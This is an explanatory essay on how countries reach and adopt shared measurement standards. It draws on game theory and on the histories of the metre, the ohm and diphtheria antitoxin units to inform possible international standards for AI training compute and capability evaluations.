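# How international agreement on AI compute or evaluation standards is reached and adopted

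## What is a measurement standard, and why is it hard to agree on one?

A measurement standard specifies a quantity, the procedure for measuring it and the reference against which people check the results. Governments and AI developers measure AI models mainly by counting the computation used to train them and by testing what the finished models can do. Some laws now impose duties based on these measurements, but a figure from one country means little in another unless both use the same standard. Countries have negotiated standards for well over a century, for things such as the metre, the strength of drugs, the size of nuclear explosions and the capital of banks. Some of these standards took the form of treaties, and others began as voluntary rules. Governments sometimes rejected standards that their own experts had helped to write.

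### The parts of a standard

A petrol pump is a familiar example. The quantity is the volume of fuel in litres. A careful rule also states the temperature, because petrol expands as it warms. For the procedure, an inspector runs petrol into a measuring can and compares the level with the pump's display. The can is the reference. A laboratory has checked its volume against a more accurate vessel, which another laboratory has checked against a better one, and so on up to the national standard. Cai (2020) describes this sequence as a traceability chain in *International Regulatory Co-operation and International Organisations*, a study of the International Bureau of Weights and Measures. Each step down the chain loses some precision, but the equipment becomes cheaper and sturdier, so an inspector can use it at the roadside.

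Most standards also come with a threshold, a value above which a legal duty or an agreed limit applies. For the pump, it is the largest error the law permits. The laboratories that do the testing also have to be checked. In an interlaboratory comparison, several laboratories measure the same thing to see whether their results agree. If they do, countries may agree to mutual recognition, a commitment to accept one another's results without repeating the tests. For a drug, the reference can be a physical sample instead of an instrument. An agreed body keeps this sample, called a reference preparation, so that others can compare their own samples with it.

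Metrologists, who study measurement, use "measurement standard" more narrowly to mean the reference apparatus or material, and call written rules "documentary standards". The broader sense, which includes written rules, is more useful for AI because those rules are most of what governments have to argue about.

A standard for training compute would define how to count the total FLOP used to produce a model. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. (FLOP per second measures speed instead.) It is hard to agree on which operations to include in the total. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, points out that developers who publish figures for a final training run usually leave out the runs that came before it. If a developer uses 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP on trial runs and 8 × 10²⁴ on the final run, the total is 1.2 × 10²⁵,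 which is above a threshold of 10²⁵ even though the final run alone is below it.

The standard would also have to specify a procedure for measuring compute, because many available tools only estimate it. The reference might be a logged training run with a known total, which anyone could use to test a counting tool. The check might be an audit by someone with access to the developer's records. CSET likens the idea to the accounting principles that let a lender compare two firms' books.

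Even a perfect count would be a proxy, a quantity people measure because it tracks another that matters more and is harder to measure. Governments mostly care about what a model can do. Pretraining loss is another proxy. It measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training, and a lower loss means better predictions.

An evaluation is a more direct measure because it tests what a model can do or how it behaves. The quantity measured might be the share of a fixed set of hacking tasks that a model completes. The procedure has to specify how many attempts the model gets, with which tools and for how long. It also has to specify how much effort goes into capability elicitation, which means prompting and equipping a model so that the test shows what it can do. Two honest laboratories that make these choices differently can report different scores for the same model. The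 reference would be the task set, perhaps with the scores of human experts, and the threshold might be a score above which the developer has to add safeguards. A second laboratory would repeat the test to check the result.

Once negotiators have agreed on what to include, a count of arithmetic operations has a true value that they could find with good enough records. A capability score has much less meaning apart from the procedure that produced it, so parties to an evaluation standard have more to agree on before they can compare results.

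### Agreement, adoption and compliance

Agreement means that the parties settle on a standard, and adoption means that they put it into law or practice. Compliance means that those being measured, often firms, follow it. Reports of diplomatic success tend not to distinguish between the three.

The Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty of 1997, shows that countries can agree to a target without meeting it (Barrett, 2008, *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*). The negotiated text gave the United States a target of 7 per cent below its 1990 emissions, but the country then declined to ratify. Canada ratified with a target of 6 per cent below, but the government that ratified never adopted the policies to meet it, and in 2005 Canada's emissions were about 30 per cent above the target. Wide membership is also weak evidence that a treaty works. Nearly every country had joined Kyoto's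 parent treaty, the Framework Convention on Climate Change, and compliance was perfect because the convention did not require anyone to cut emissions. By Barrett's test, a treaty has to attract members and get them to comply while requiring a substantial change in what they do.

The legal form of a standard when it is agreed is a poor guide to how compulsory it will become. A treaty binds the governments that ratify it, which usually then need domestic law to bind firms. Seventeen states signed such a treaty, the Metre Convention, in 1875. A voluntary standard binds nobody at first. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is a non-governmental body whose members are national standards organisations, and firms are free to ignore what it publishes. But a government can copy a voluntary standard into regulation, and a large buyer can write it into contracts. Trade agreements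 add to the pressure to adopt it because they favour international standards (Mattli and Büthe, 2003, *Setting International Standards*). Financial regulators have also mostly produced non-binding agreements, yet the European Union based a directive on one of them, which covered the capital that banks must hold (Simmons, 2001, *The International Politics of Harmonization*).

### Two countries, two rules

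Suppose countries A and B each have a working rule for counting training compute. Both would gain from a common rule, since developers could count once and regulators could understand each other's figures. But each would prefer its own rule, because its firms already keep their records by it. The table below ranks the outcomes for each country from 1 (worst) to 4 (best), a convention Mattli and Büthe also use, with A's rank listed first.

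| | B uses A's rule | B uses B's rule |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses A's rule** | 4, 3 | 2, 2 |
| **A uses B's rule** | 1, 1 | 3, 4 |

Once the two countries use the same rule, neither has a reason to leave it. If both use A's rule and B goes back to its own, B's payoff drops from 3 to 2. If A switches instead, its payoff drops from 4 to 1. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium, and this game, the "Battle of the Sexes", has two, one for each country's rule. The countries don't need an inspector to hold them to a shared rule, but they disagree about which rule to share.

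The dispute can still leave both countries worse off, since each gets 2 if both hold out for their own rule. If they cannot talk, each might choose at random, with probabilities that leave the other nothing to gain by changing its choice. Treating the figures as amounts rather than ranks, each country then sticks to its own rule three times in four, and they fail to match five times in eight. Each gets 2.5 on average, less than the 3 it would have had by accepting the other's rule outright. This alone makes a conference with a deadline useful. Moving first also helps, because if A publicly commits to its own rule, B can do no better than follow and get 3 instead of 2.

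Mismatched measures can be expensive. NASA lost its $125 million Mars Climate Orbiter in September 1999, and many blamed a contractor, Lockheed Martin Astronautics, which worked in English units and failed to convert one set of figures into the metric units that NASA's laboratory used. Mattli and Büthe, who give this example, also cite a more hopeful point from the political scientist Duncan Snidal: adding parties hinders bargaining over a common standard much less than it hinders bargains in which everybody is tempted to cheat, and sometimes it helps.

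### When misreporting pays

Now let the two countries settle on A's rule and attach a limit to it, so that neither may train a model above a certain count. Staying under the limit means giving something up. A country that trains as it pleases and reports a low figure keeps its advantage, provided that the other is honest. The payoffs become these:

| | B reports honestly | B reports a false low figure |
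|---|---|---|
| **A reports honestly** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A reports a false low figure** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A does better by misreporting whatever B does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B is honest, and 2 instead of 1 if B is not. B faces the same choice, so both misreport and get 2 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both were honest. This is the prisoners' dilemma, and a common rule does not solve it. The agreement can fail even if only one party is tempted to cheat. If only B can cheat unnoticed, A can expect a payoff of 1, so it does better to refuse the limit and keep the 2 it has without one.

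Verification can make honesty the better choice. If inspectors catch a false report with probability *p* and the penalty is *F*, misreporting to an honest partner yields 4 − *pF* on average, compared with 3 for honesty. Honesty is therefore better once *pF* exceeds 1, and the same condition holds if the partner cheats. With a penalty of 2, inspectors must catch more than half of all false reports, and if they catch none, no penalty is large enough.

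Real checks also sometimes accuse honest parties. If they do so with probability *q*, the condition for deterrence becomes (*p* − *q*)*F* > 1. A method that catches 60 per cent of cheats and wrongly accuses 10 per cent of honest parties needs a penalty above 2, and a method that flags both equally often deters nobody. The precision of a measurement therefore helps determine which limits governments can accept.

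A penalty can be enough to enforce an agreement when everyone can see a breach. In 2002 the United States put tariffs on imported steel, and the World Trade Organization ruled against them. According to Barrett, the European Union then drew up retaliatory tariffs on politically sensitive goods, including Florida citrus, and the United States lifted its own shortly before these were due to start in December 2003. No one had to detect the steel tariffs because they were public, but a false compute count is not visible in the same way.

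In *The Paris Agreement*, a set of slides on the 2015 climate accord, Barrett (2016) writes that the international system is "very bad at enforcement" and "very good at coordination". If that is right, negotiators should look for standards that parties will want to follow once others do.

### Who wins, and why standards spread

The first payoff table leaves open which of the two common rules the countries will adopt. Stephen Krasner's 1991 article *Global Communications and National Power* argues that this depends on power. Both rules lie on what economists call the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes from which no party can gain unless another loses. Krasner studied broadcasting, telecommunications and satellites, and argued that states were fighting over which point on the frontier to choose. In radio broadcasting and remote sensing, where power was lopsided and states disagreed on basic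 principles, no common regime formed. In telecommunications and the allocation of the radio spectrum, no state could settle matters alone, so states created common rules, which changed as national power changed. If this argument is right, a standard should favour whoever was strongest when the parties agreed on it, and it should come up for renegotiation when the balance of power shifts. It would be evidence against the argument if a weak state wrote a rule and a strong one accepted it even though it lost substantially by doing so.

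Mattli and Büthe accept the game but explain differently who moves first. Drawing on an international online survey and sixty-six interviews with standards experts, they argue that when standard-setting goes global, some firms hear of it early and arrive with a settled position because their national standards bodies fit the structure of the international ones. They call this fit "institutional complementarity" and regard its effect as largely accidental, since nobody designed the national bodies with it in mind. Their main contrast is between Europe and the United States. In a later book, *The New Global Rulers*, they say explicitly that influence in these bodies goes to domestic organisations that can supply timely information and "speak with a single voice", and does not depend on a state's economic power.

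The prediction is that early, well-organised participants get their preferred rule adopted even when a larger economy opposes it, and that latecomers adapt to it. The evidence comes from product standards, which private bodies write and firms mostly want. It is much less certain that the prediction holds for governments bargaining over weapons or frontier AI.

Simmons starts from a market so large that its regulators can act alone. In finance this was the United States, whose shares made up nearly half of the value of the world's stock markets at the time. The United States would lose more by changing its own preferred rule than by trying to change everybody else's. The dominant centre therefore regulates first, for domestic reasons, and what happens next depends on whether other countries gain by copying its rule and whether the centre is harmed if they don't.

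| | Others gain by copying | Others gain by resisting |
|---|---|---|
| **The centre suffers if others do not copy** | Markets spread the rule; an international body informs and advises | The centre applies pressure, often through an international body that also monitors |
| **The centre hardly suffers** | The rule spreads piecemeal, with weak institutions or none | No common rule is likely |

The misreporting problem belongs in the top right-hand cell. Countries with a reason to resist a rule also have a reason to misreport what they do, and Simmons expects the international body in that cell to gather its own information. Bank capital is her example for the top left-hand cell. The American and British central banks agreed on a common approach, and central bankers from the G-10, a group of rich economies, adopted guidelines in December 1987. By some accounts, Japan, Germany and France accepted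 this approach with minor changes because they feared their banks might otherwise fall short of the standards in the two dominant financial centres.

This is a harsher picture than the first payoff table, in which both countries gain. Simmons allows that the followers might have preferred no new rule, but the centre's decision removed that option. Her cases give the framework only modest support, because she chose four areas of finance to illustrate the four combinations. Cases from other fields are a better test. If she is right, the standard should start in the largest market, and a strong monitoring body should appear only where others gain by resisting and their resistance hurts the centre.

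In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), Barrett asks how treaties can make cooperation worthwhile, given that most environmental treaties hardly change what states do. One of his answers is a standard that becomes more attractive as more countries adopt it. The usual example is oil tankers, whose owners gain more from fitting pollution-reducing equipment as more ports comply with the agreement. Once membership reaches a critical size, joining becomes the better choice (Narita and Wagner, 2017, *Strategic uncertainty, indeterminacy, and the formation of international environmental agreements*).

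In a simplified version of a model that Barrett published in 2006, ten countries each decide whether to adopt a standard. Adopting is worth 4 to each country, before costs. The cost is 10 for a country that adopts alone, and it falls by 1 for every other country that has adopted. A lone adopter therefore loses 6. A country breaks even if six others have adopted and gains 1 if seven have. If all ten adopt, each gains 3. As before, there are two stable outcomes, one where no country adopts and one where all ten do, but this time every country prefers the second, and the obstacle is the risk of adopting first.

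A treaty can remove that risk. *Getting to Zero* (Barrett, 2022) describes one with three stages: countries decide separately whether to join, the members decide together whether to switch, and each outsider then decides whether to switch. The members switch only if there are enough of them to lead the outsiders to switch too. In the paper's example of ten countries, that takes seven members. When the seven switch, each has six other adopters and breaks even. The three outsiders then each have seven adopters to join, so they switch as well, and every country ends with a gain of 3. Adoption should therefore be slow or absent until it reaches a critical number of countries, and quick after that. If a country's benefit from switching does not grow with the number of other adopters, adoption should not speed up in this way, and the dilemma remains.

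Narita and Wagner add that adoption takes years, and countries that adopt early may profit only if others follow, while the others have no reason to follow unless some country has gone first. More than one outcome is therefore possible, depending on what countries expect of each other. A declared long-term goal can help by shaping these expectations. The role of expectations also makes Barrett's account harder to refute, since a standard may stall because of its costs or only because its members are pessimistic about whether others will adopt it.

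In Barrett's model the ten countries are identical, and any seven are enough. Krasner and Simmons would reply that it matters a great deal which seven. A standard that spread without the largest economy would support Barrett on this point, while Simmons would be supported if other countries copied a standard as soon as a single dominant market adopted it.

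## How did the metre and the ohm become international standards?

France had used the metre for decades before other governments signed a treaty about it. Countries disagreed little about its length, but they argued about who would keep the reference and how everyone else could check against it. The ohm came out of a dispute between telegraph engineers about what the reference should be.

### The French metre

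Before the Revolution, measures in France varied by town and trade. *The evolution of the metre* (Physics World, 2025) gives an estimate of 250,000 different measures in all. Astronomers wanted to replace them with a length taken from nature. *The origins of the metric system in France and the Metre Convention* (Débarbat and Quinn, 2019) recounts that as early as 1671, Jean Picard suggested using the length of a pendulum that beats seconds. The politician Talleyrand proposed the same idea to the National Assembly in March 1790. The decree that followed provided for English help in fixing the units and allowed six months for the old measures to be phased out.

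The Academy of Sciences then preferred a length taken from the Earth, one ten-millionth of the distance from the pole to the equator. Two astronomers, Delambre and Méchain, surveyed the meridian between Dunkirk and Barcelona, finishing in 1798. Before they had finished, the government adopted a provisional metre in 1793, calculated from a survey of 1740, and sent out metal bars of that length in 1795 and 1796. The bars were about a third of a millimetre too long. Scientists from six republics and three kingdoms came to Paris to check the final calculations, but most of the republics were French client states, and Britain, which was at war with France, took no part. In June 1799 France deposited a platinum metre and a platinum kilogram in its National Archives.

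Most people in France kept using the old measures. An order of 1800 made the decimal system compulsory from September 1801 but tolerated some of the old names. In 1812 Napoleon let shopkeepers sell by a "pound" of 500 grams and an "ell" of 12 decimetres, while primary schools had to teach the metric system alone. The mixture confused people and cost some of them money. A law of July 1837 repealed the concession and banned all other measures from 1 January 1840, with penalties under the criminal code. France took almost 45 years to get from its first metric law, in April 1795, to this ban, even though it had its own police and schools to enforce the change.

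By then, better surveys suggested that the metre did not match the Earth. It is about a fifth of a millimetre too short. In 1841 the Bureau des longitudes, the state's astronomical office, concluded that nobody should ever change the length fixed in 1799, so in practice the metre was now the length of a bar in Paris. Jayson (2015), in *The Daniell Cell, Ohm's Law and the Emergence of the International System*, treats decisions like this as an admission that a reliable standard mattered more than a natural one.

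### From a survey problem to a treaty

Other countries began to use metric units after France exhibited a set at London's Great Exhibition of 1851. The Conservatoire des arts et métiers, a Paris technical institute, held a copy of the bar in the Archives, and other countries had to rely on copies of that copy. Cai reports that differences among these copies and the dependence on France held back adoption.

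Geodesists, who measure the shape of the Earth, had the most reason to complain, because maps do not join up at a border when the surveyors on each side use bars of slightly different length. In 1861 a Prussian officer, Johann Jacob Baeyer, proposed a joint survey of central Europe, which led to conferences in Berlin in 1864 and 1867. The 1867 conference recommended a new European prototype of the metre, made under an international commission, and a European bureau of weights and measures to look after it. The new bar was to differ as little as possible from the one in Paris, so the geodesists accepted the French unit but wanted a say over the bar that defined it.

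This alarmed the French scientific bodies, because the proposal did not place the bureau in France. In 1869 the French government invited every state with which it had diplomatic relations to send delegates to a metre commission in Paris. It planned for a French section to make the new prototype with advice from the foreign members, and the invitation did not mention the bureau. Twenty-four governments accepted. The commission first met in August 1870, but France was at war with Prussia and many delegates could not come, so little happened until 1872. That year the commission adopted the Berlin idea instead and recommended a neutral international institute in Paris, paid for by the governments that signed.

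Twenty states sent representatives to the diplomatic conference that opened on 1 March 1875. They agreed that an institute should make and distribute the new standards, but not on whether it should outlive that task. Wilhelm Foerster, the director of the Berlin Observatory, proposed a permanent scientific laboratory. A rival proposal would have turned the institute into a storeroom once the bars were finished. Débarbat and Quinn list the objections to permanence:

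- The British government expected the cost to grow, feared a bad precedent, and had no interest in adopting the metric system anyway.
- The Dutch delegate thought a permanent institute would have too much power and poor staff, since little interesting work would remain.
- Portugal's delegate was Arthur Morin, a Frenchman and the head of the Conservatoire, who wanted the work for his own institute.

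France took no side until the scientific delegates had failed to agree. Its delegate, the chemist Jean-Baptiste Dumas, then backed the permanent laboratory, and his support won over most of the undecided. Only the Netherlands voted for the storeroom, while Britain and Portugal abstained. When somebody tried to postpone the decision, the German representative replied that his government had come to found a permanent institution and had authorised him to sign for one. Seventeen states signed on 20 May, including Portugal but not Britain or the Netherlands.

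The Berlin conference proposed a bureau three years before the war between France and Germany began. This makes it doubtful that the idea came from a wish to reconcile the two countries after the war, although Physics World describes that as the bureau's original purpose. Reconciliation may still help to explain why Germany was so content to see the bureau built in Paris.

### What the treaty created and what it left out

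The Metre Convention set up a laboratory, the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM, from its French initials). A committee of fourteen members, each from a different state, directs its work. A General Conference of all the member governments sits above the committee, must meet at least once every six years and gives each state one vote. The negotiators shared out control carefully. According to the English version published in the United States, *Convention-Weights and Measures*, opening the prototype vault took three keys, one each for the head of the French archives, the president of the committee and the director of the bureau.

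The treaty also dealt with Britain's worry about money, at least on paper. The building and instruments could cost no more than 400,000 francs. While the new prototypes were being prepared, the annual budget was 75,000 francs, which the committee could raise to as much as 100,000. Afterwards the budget fell to 50,000. Any state could leave after twelve years by giving a year's notice.

No article of the Metre Convention required a member to use metric units at home. The closest it came was its rule for sharing the bureau's costs, which multiplied each state's population by three if the metric system was compulsory there, by two if it was optional and by one otherwise. A state that kept its old measures therefore paid a third as much as a state with the same population where the metric system was compulsory. It still benefited, because the bureau's duties included comparing the metric prototypes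 with non-metric standards.

Making the prototypes took another fourteen years. A first melt of 250 kilograms of platinum and iridium contained traces of iron, and the London firm Johnson Matthey supplied most of the metal finally used. The committee chose the finished pieces closest to the metre and kilogram of the Archives as the international prototypes. The first General Conference approved them in 1889, and the member states drew lots for the national copies.

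### Signing without adopting

The United States adopted the international metre and kilogram as its reference standards but did not require its citizens to use metric units. It signed the Metre Convention in 1875 and ratified it in 1878. Congress had made metric measures lawful but not compulsory in 1866, and ratification did not change that. In 1893 the federal office of weights and measures began to define the yard and the pound as fixed fractions of the metre and kilogram, using the standards it had received from the International Bureau of Weights and Measures. A 1975 law encouraged people to convert to metric units but kept conversion voluntary, and American road signs still give distances in miles.

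Britain joined in 1884, nine years after refusing to sign. Parliament made metric measures lawful in trade in 1897, and the government began to support a general changeover in 1965, but shops did not have to price loose goods by the kilogram until 2000. British road signs are in miles too. The date a country joined the treaty is therefore a poor guide to when its shops adopted metric measures. A founding member and a latecomer both spent more than a century in the treaty without fully changing over, while France had banned its old measures 35 years before the treaty existed.

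Some states never joined. In a 2022 resolution, the General Conference noted that "a significant number of States" still took no part in the bureau's work. It passed another resolution, on universal adherence, in October 2026. Its draft, in BIPM's *Projets de résolution* (2026), offered free observer status to countries that use the international units but have not joined.

### Recognising one another's measurements

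National laboratories can all hold good copies of a standard and still distrust one another's certificates. By the 1990s this was causing problems for trade. A regulator might require a foreign factory's instruments to be traceable to the regulator's own national laboratory, even when the national laboratory in the factory's country was just as good. BIPM (2015) gives this as one reason for a new arrangement. The others were the spread of accreditation, which requires laboratories to prove their competence, and the growth of regional metrology organisations.

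The directors of 38 national laboratories signed the arrangement, known as the CIPM MRA, in Paris on 14 October 1999. Débarbat and Quinn stress that it is not a treaty. It is meant to give governments a "secure technical foundation" for wider agreements on trade and regulation, according to *The essential points of the BIPM Mutual Recognition Arrangement (MRA)*, a summary from Ireland's standards authority, NSAI.

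It works through interlaboratory comparisons, the most important of which are called key comparisons. Suppose several laboratories weigh the same metal cylinder in turn, and the organisers combine the results into a reference value of 1 kilogram plus 40 micrograms. One laboratory reports 1 kilogram plus 65 micrograms, which differs from the reference value by 25 micrograms. If the uncertainty of that difference is 30 micrograms, the result is consistent with the others. Had the laboratory reported 1 kilogram plus 100 micrograms, the difference would be 60 micrograms, and the laboratory would have to find its mistake or report a larger uncertainty.

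Each laboratory then lists the measurements it claims it can make, with the range and uncertainty of each. Experts from other laboratories in its region review these claims and the evidence that its quality system is sound, and experts from other regions can challenge the claims. Those that pass review go into a public database at the BIPM. Participating laboratories recognise certificates for measurements covered by a published claim, and a customer abroad can look the claim up.

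This gives laboratories a reason to be honest about their accuracy, because their peers may expose any overstatement at the next comparison. It also helps that the laboratories do not compete for anything very valuable. According to BIPM's *Calibration and Measurement Capabilities*, the database held 1,290 key comparisons and 26,448 published capabilities from 262 participants in November 2026. Those participants come from more than 100 countries with about 98 per cent of the world's GDP (BIPM, 2026). But the directors' signatures do not bind regulators, so a government can still reject a foreign certificate, subject to its trade commitments.

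### Changing the definition and keeping the size

The bureau began looking for a better standard almost as soon as it had the new metre bar. It invited the American physicist Albert Michelson to measure the prototype against the red light of cadmium, and in 1892 he and René Benoît counted 1,553,163.8 wavelengths to the metre. A second measurement in 1906 gave 1,553,164.13, a difference of about two parts in ten million. But the General Conference did not redefine the metre by a wavelength until 1960, partly because engineers had no pressing need for anything better than the bar. It used krypton instead of cadmium and chose the number of wavelengths to agree with the 1906 result. In 1983 it redefined the metre as the distance light travels in 1/299,792,458 of a second.

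The kilogram remained a piece of metal for much longer. Jayson puts its drift relative to its copies since 1889 at about 50 micrograms, or five parts in a hundred million. Because the prototype defined the kilogram, if it lost a few atoms, the measured mass of everything else rose slightly.

A device called a Kibble balance offered a solution. It balances an object's weight against an electromagnetic force, which physicists can measure using quantum effects that depend on the Planck constant. The device can therefore be used to calculate the constant from a known mass, or a mass from a known value of the constant. For years laboratories used masses traceable to the old kilogram to measure the constant as precisely as they could. In November 2018 the General Conference fixed the constant at a value taken from those measurements, and from 20 May 2019 laboratories could use that value to determine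 mass. The change left the size of the kilogram the same, to within the uncertainty of the experiments.

A few specialists noticed the change, but it made no difference to shops and factories. The volt used in the best electrical laboratories shifted by about one part in ten million, because those laboratories had been using slightly different constants since 1990. The experiments that realise the new kilogram do not yet agree closely enough for each country to rely on its own, so laboratories share an averaged value.

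The second may be the next unit to be redefined. The best optical clocks are up to a hundred times more accurate than the caesium clocks that define it now. But according to the draft resolution for the October 2026 conference, there was no consensus on which atoms to use, some of the agreed criteria were still unmet, and the target for a decision was 2030. The bureau's experts normally set the conditions for a change in advance and keep the old definition in force until the new one meets them.

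### Two ways to define a unit of resistance

Telegraph engineers needed to measure electrical resistance to locate faults. If a line touched the ground somewhere, they could measure the resistance up to the fault, divide by the resistance per kilometre and send a crew to the right place. French engineers used a kilometre of iron telegraph wire, 4 millimetres thick, as their unit. It came to about 10 ohms, so a fault measured at 300 ohms would be about 30 kilometres away. But Borvon (2012), in *History of the electrical units*, notes that the value varied with the quality of the iron, and each company had its own standard.

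This was not good enough for undersea cables, since nobody could walk along the line looking for the break. Britain led the cable business. In 1861 two of its telegraph engineers, Latimer Clark and Charles Bright, called for a common system of electrical units, and the British Association for the Advancement of Science formed a committee. Its members came to include James Clerk Maxwell and William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, who had worked on the Atlantic cables.

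The committee wanted an "absolute" unit of resistance, one derived from length, mass and time. Its members spun a coil of wire in the Earth's magnetic field and measured how far a small magnet at the centre turned. They could then calculate the coil's resistance from its size, its speed and the magnet's angle, without comparing it with any other resistance. In their system, resistance has the dimensions of speed, and the basic unit, one centimetre per second, is too small to be useful, so they multiplied it by 10⁹. According to Grant and Thompson's *Standardization of the Ohm as a Unit of Electrical Resistance, 1861-1867*, the resulting unit closely met the needs of telegraph engineers. By 1865 the committee had made resistance coils of this value and sent them to scientists and to the directors of public telegraphs in several countries.

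In Germany, Werner Siemens, whose firm built telegraph lines and instruments, had already proposed a simpler unit, the resistance of a column of mercury one metre long and one square millimetre in cross-section at the temperature of melting ice. Mercury is easy to purify, so any competent laboratory could make the standard itself, without a spinning coil or a copy sent from London. The British committee had considered the mercury column and rejected it. Critics considered Siemens's unit arbitrary because it had no simple relation to energy or force, though critics of the British unit could reply that hardly anyone was able to reproduce it.

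Both objections were fair. An absolute unit makes the equations work without conversion factors, which began to matter more when engineers moved on from telegraphs to lighting and motors. A mercury column gives people something to measure against in everyday work. The coils from London did not settle the dispute, and the two camps coexisted for two decades. By 1881, according to Jayson, countries were using 15 units of resistance, 12 of electromotive force and 10 of current.

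### The compromise of 1881

That year Paris held an international exhibition of electricity, along with a congress of about 250 delegates from 28 countries. The delegates formed a large committee on units under Jean-Baptiste Dumas, the chemist who had spoken for France at the metre conference. Eleuthère Mascart, the secretary of the congress, whose account Borvon reproduces, remembered objections at the committee's second session from people who did not grasp what was at stake. Dumas ended the session early because he could see that it would not reach a decision.

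The next day William Siemens, Werner's brother, who lived in England, helped to arrange a dinner at Thomson's hotel, where seven scientists and engineers from Britain and Germany met Mascart. After much hesitation, Werner Siemens accepted the British system on condition that the text described it as a system "for practical use", and Mascart wrote down the agreement. An even smaller group chose the names ampere, coulomb and farad at a restaurant. The congress approved the whole system on 21 September, which surprised committee members who had not heard about the dinner.

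Mascart was at that dinner and may have exaggerated its importance. But the terms were a real compromise. They defined the ohm as 10⁹ absolute units, as the British wanted, and made its physical standard a column of mercury with a cross-section of one square millimetre at 0 °C, as Siemens wanted. Nobody yet knew how long the column had to be to match the British definition, so the congress left the length to an international commission.

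### Correcting the number

In 1884 the commission settled on 106 centimetres of mercury and called the result the "legal ohm". No government ever made it legal, according to Silsbee (1949) in *Establishment and Maintenance of the Electrical Units*, a history from the American standards laboratory. Better measurements soon pointed to 106.3 centimetres, which a congress in Chicago recognised in 1893. The original British coils had been further from this figure. Siemens's one-metre column measured about 0.9536 of a British unit, so a full British unit corresponded to roughly 104.9 centimetres of mercury, more than 1 per cent short of its intended value.

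The Chicago congress made a new mistake by giving the ohm, the ampere and the volt each an independent physical standard: mercury for the ohm, the rate at which a current deposits silver for the ampere, and a chemical cell for the volt. Under Ohm's law, one ampere through one ohm produces exactly one volt, so any two of these units determine the third. If the three standards did not match, the standard ampere multiplied by the standard ohm might come to 1.001 standard volts, and engineers would have to carry a correction through every calculation. The United States wrote the Chicago units into law in 1894. The new national laboratories in Germany, Britain and America then found that the physical standards differed measurably from the absolute units they were supposed to equal.

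Everyone agreed that the ohm should be one of the two independent units, but they disagreed over whether the other should be the ampere or the volt. In Silsbee's words, the discussion "waxed violent". A preparatory meeting recommended the ampere. An article in the Hungarian journal *Technikatörténeti szemle* (1978) explains that the meeting also advised against holding an official congress until the national laboratories' measurements agreed satisfactorily.

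The conference finally met in London in October 1908, with 46 delegates from 26 countries. It distinguished the ideal ohm, which remained 10⁹ absolute units, from an "international ohm" defined using mercury, which was close enough to the ideal to put into law. In 1910 scientists from four national laboratories compared their standards in Washington and found that the German and British ohms differed by only ten parts in a million. They took the mean, and the laboratories used common values from 1 January 1911. The silver standard was more difficult. Wrapping one of its electrodes in filter paper shifted the result by 150 parts in a million, and no official body ever adopted its full specification.

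### Why the parties agreed

The Metre Convention required little of its members. They could keep their own units and foresee the costs, and each got a vote and a certified copy of the prototype. France gave up sole control of the reference, but it stayed near Paris. Germany, which had just won a war against France, accepted a French unit and a French site because it got joint control. This fits poorly with Krasner's view that the stronger power picks the standard. The others went ahead without Britain because a shared metre was useful to them whether or not Britain used it. No member had a reason to cheat, since a country with a false metre would mostly have misled its own surveyors and manufacturers.

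Commercial interests were at stake in the choice of the ohm, but the rival units differed by only about 5 per cent, and a simple factor converted one into the other. The losing side would have to relabel its instruments but not rebuild its lines. The British cared most about the definition and Siemens about the physical reference, so both could get what they wanted. The congress left the length of the mercury column open, which avoided a fight over a number that nobody could yet measure well.

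The ohm's value still had to be determined, and the first attempt came too early for any government to use. The organisers of the London conference waited until the laboratories agreed. The international ohm that the conference produced lasted until 1948, when the laboratories replaced the mercury column with direct measurements of the absolute unit that the British committee had proposed in the 1860s.

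## How was a standard agreed for drugs whose strength could not be measured directly?

Physicists could keep improving their measurements of the ohm because it was defined in terms of length, mass and time, but makers of the first biological medicines had no such definition of strength. In the 1890s doctors began to treat diphtheria, an infection that killed many children, with serum from horses immunised against the diphtheria toxin. The serum contained an antitoxin that nobody could separate out and weigh, so laboratories had to test a bottle's strength by injecting animals and counting how many survived.

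### Units that depended on mice

*Questions of quality* (Hardy, 2010), a history of Denmark's State Serum Institute, describes how the serum's strength varied unpredictably with the horse, the toxin, the method of immunisation and the date of bleeding. Doctors needed a number to work out the dose, so laboratories soon adopted a unit, defined as the smallest amount of serum that neutralised the smallest lethal dose of toxin in a mouse or guinea pig.

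Countries tested serum on different mice. A more resistant mouse takes more toxin to kill, so more serum is needed to save it. The historian Karl Jensen, whom Hardy quotes, writes that German mice were very sensitive, French mice were difficult to kill and English mice were "pure rubbish". As a result, a French unit contained more antitoxin than a German one, and a German unit more than an English one. In 1896 a commission of the *Lancet*, the British medical journal, concluded that the English products did not work. That year a young Danish doctor, Thorvald Madsen, called for an international unit in his dissertation.

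According to *The Role of Reference Materials in the Research and Development*, Paul Ehrlich, who tested antitoxin for the German state, traced the discrepancies to laboratories testing their serums with toxins of different strengths. In 1897 he introduced a reference preparation, a dried antitoxin serum stored under vacuum, with an assigned number of units. A unit was now defined as a certain amount of this serum, rather than by its effect on mice. A laboratory could measure the strength of its toxin against the reference, then use that toxin to test a new batch of serum.

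The reference had to keep its strength, and other laboratories needed samples of it. The system therefore needed a laboratory to maintain and distribute the reference (Borowy 2011, *International health work*). Ehrlich's institute in Frankfurt took on this role, and other countries accepted its reference until 1914. Even the Pasteur Institute in Paris, a rival producer, largely adapted German procedures for measuring its serums (*Culture of standardization*).

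### The war and the League of Nations

The First World War cut laboratories off from Frankfurt just as armies needed huge amounts of serum against tetanus, which infected wounds. New units and tests came into use. Hardy reports that one German unit of tetanus antitoxin equalled 67 American units, or around 3,000 French ones. The British army's standard dose from October 1914 was 500 units. A doctor used to American serum who injected 500 French units would have given about one forty-fifth of the intended dose. René Gautier, the secretary of the League of Nations' committee on biological standards, later wrote that a single standard could have averted many deaths. An error of that size makes his claim easy to believe, although he had an interest in making it.

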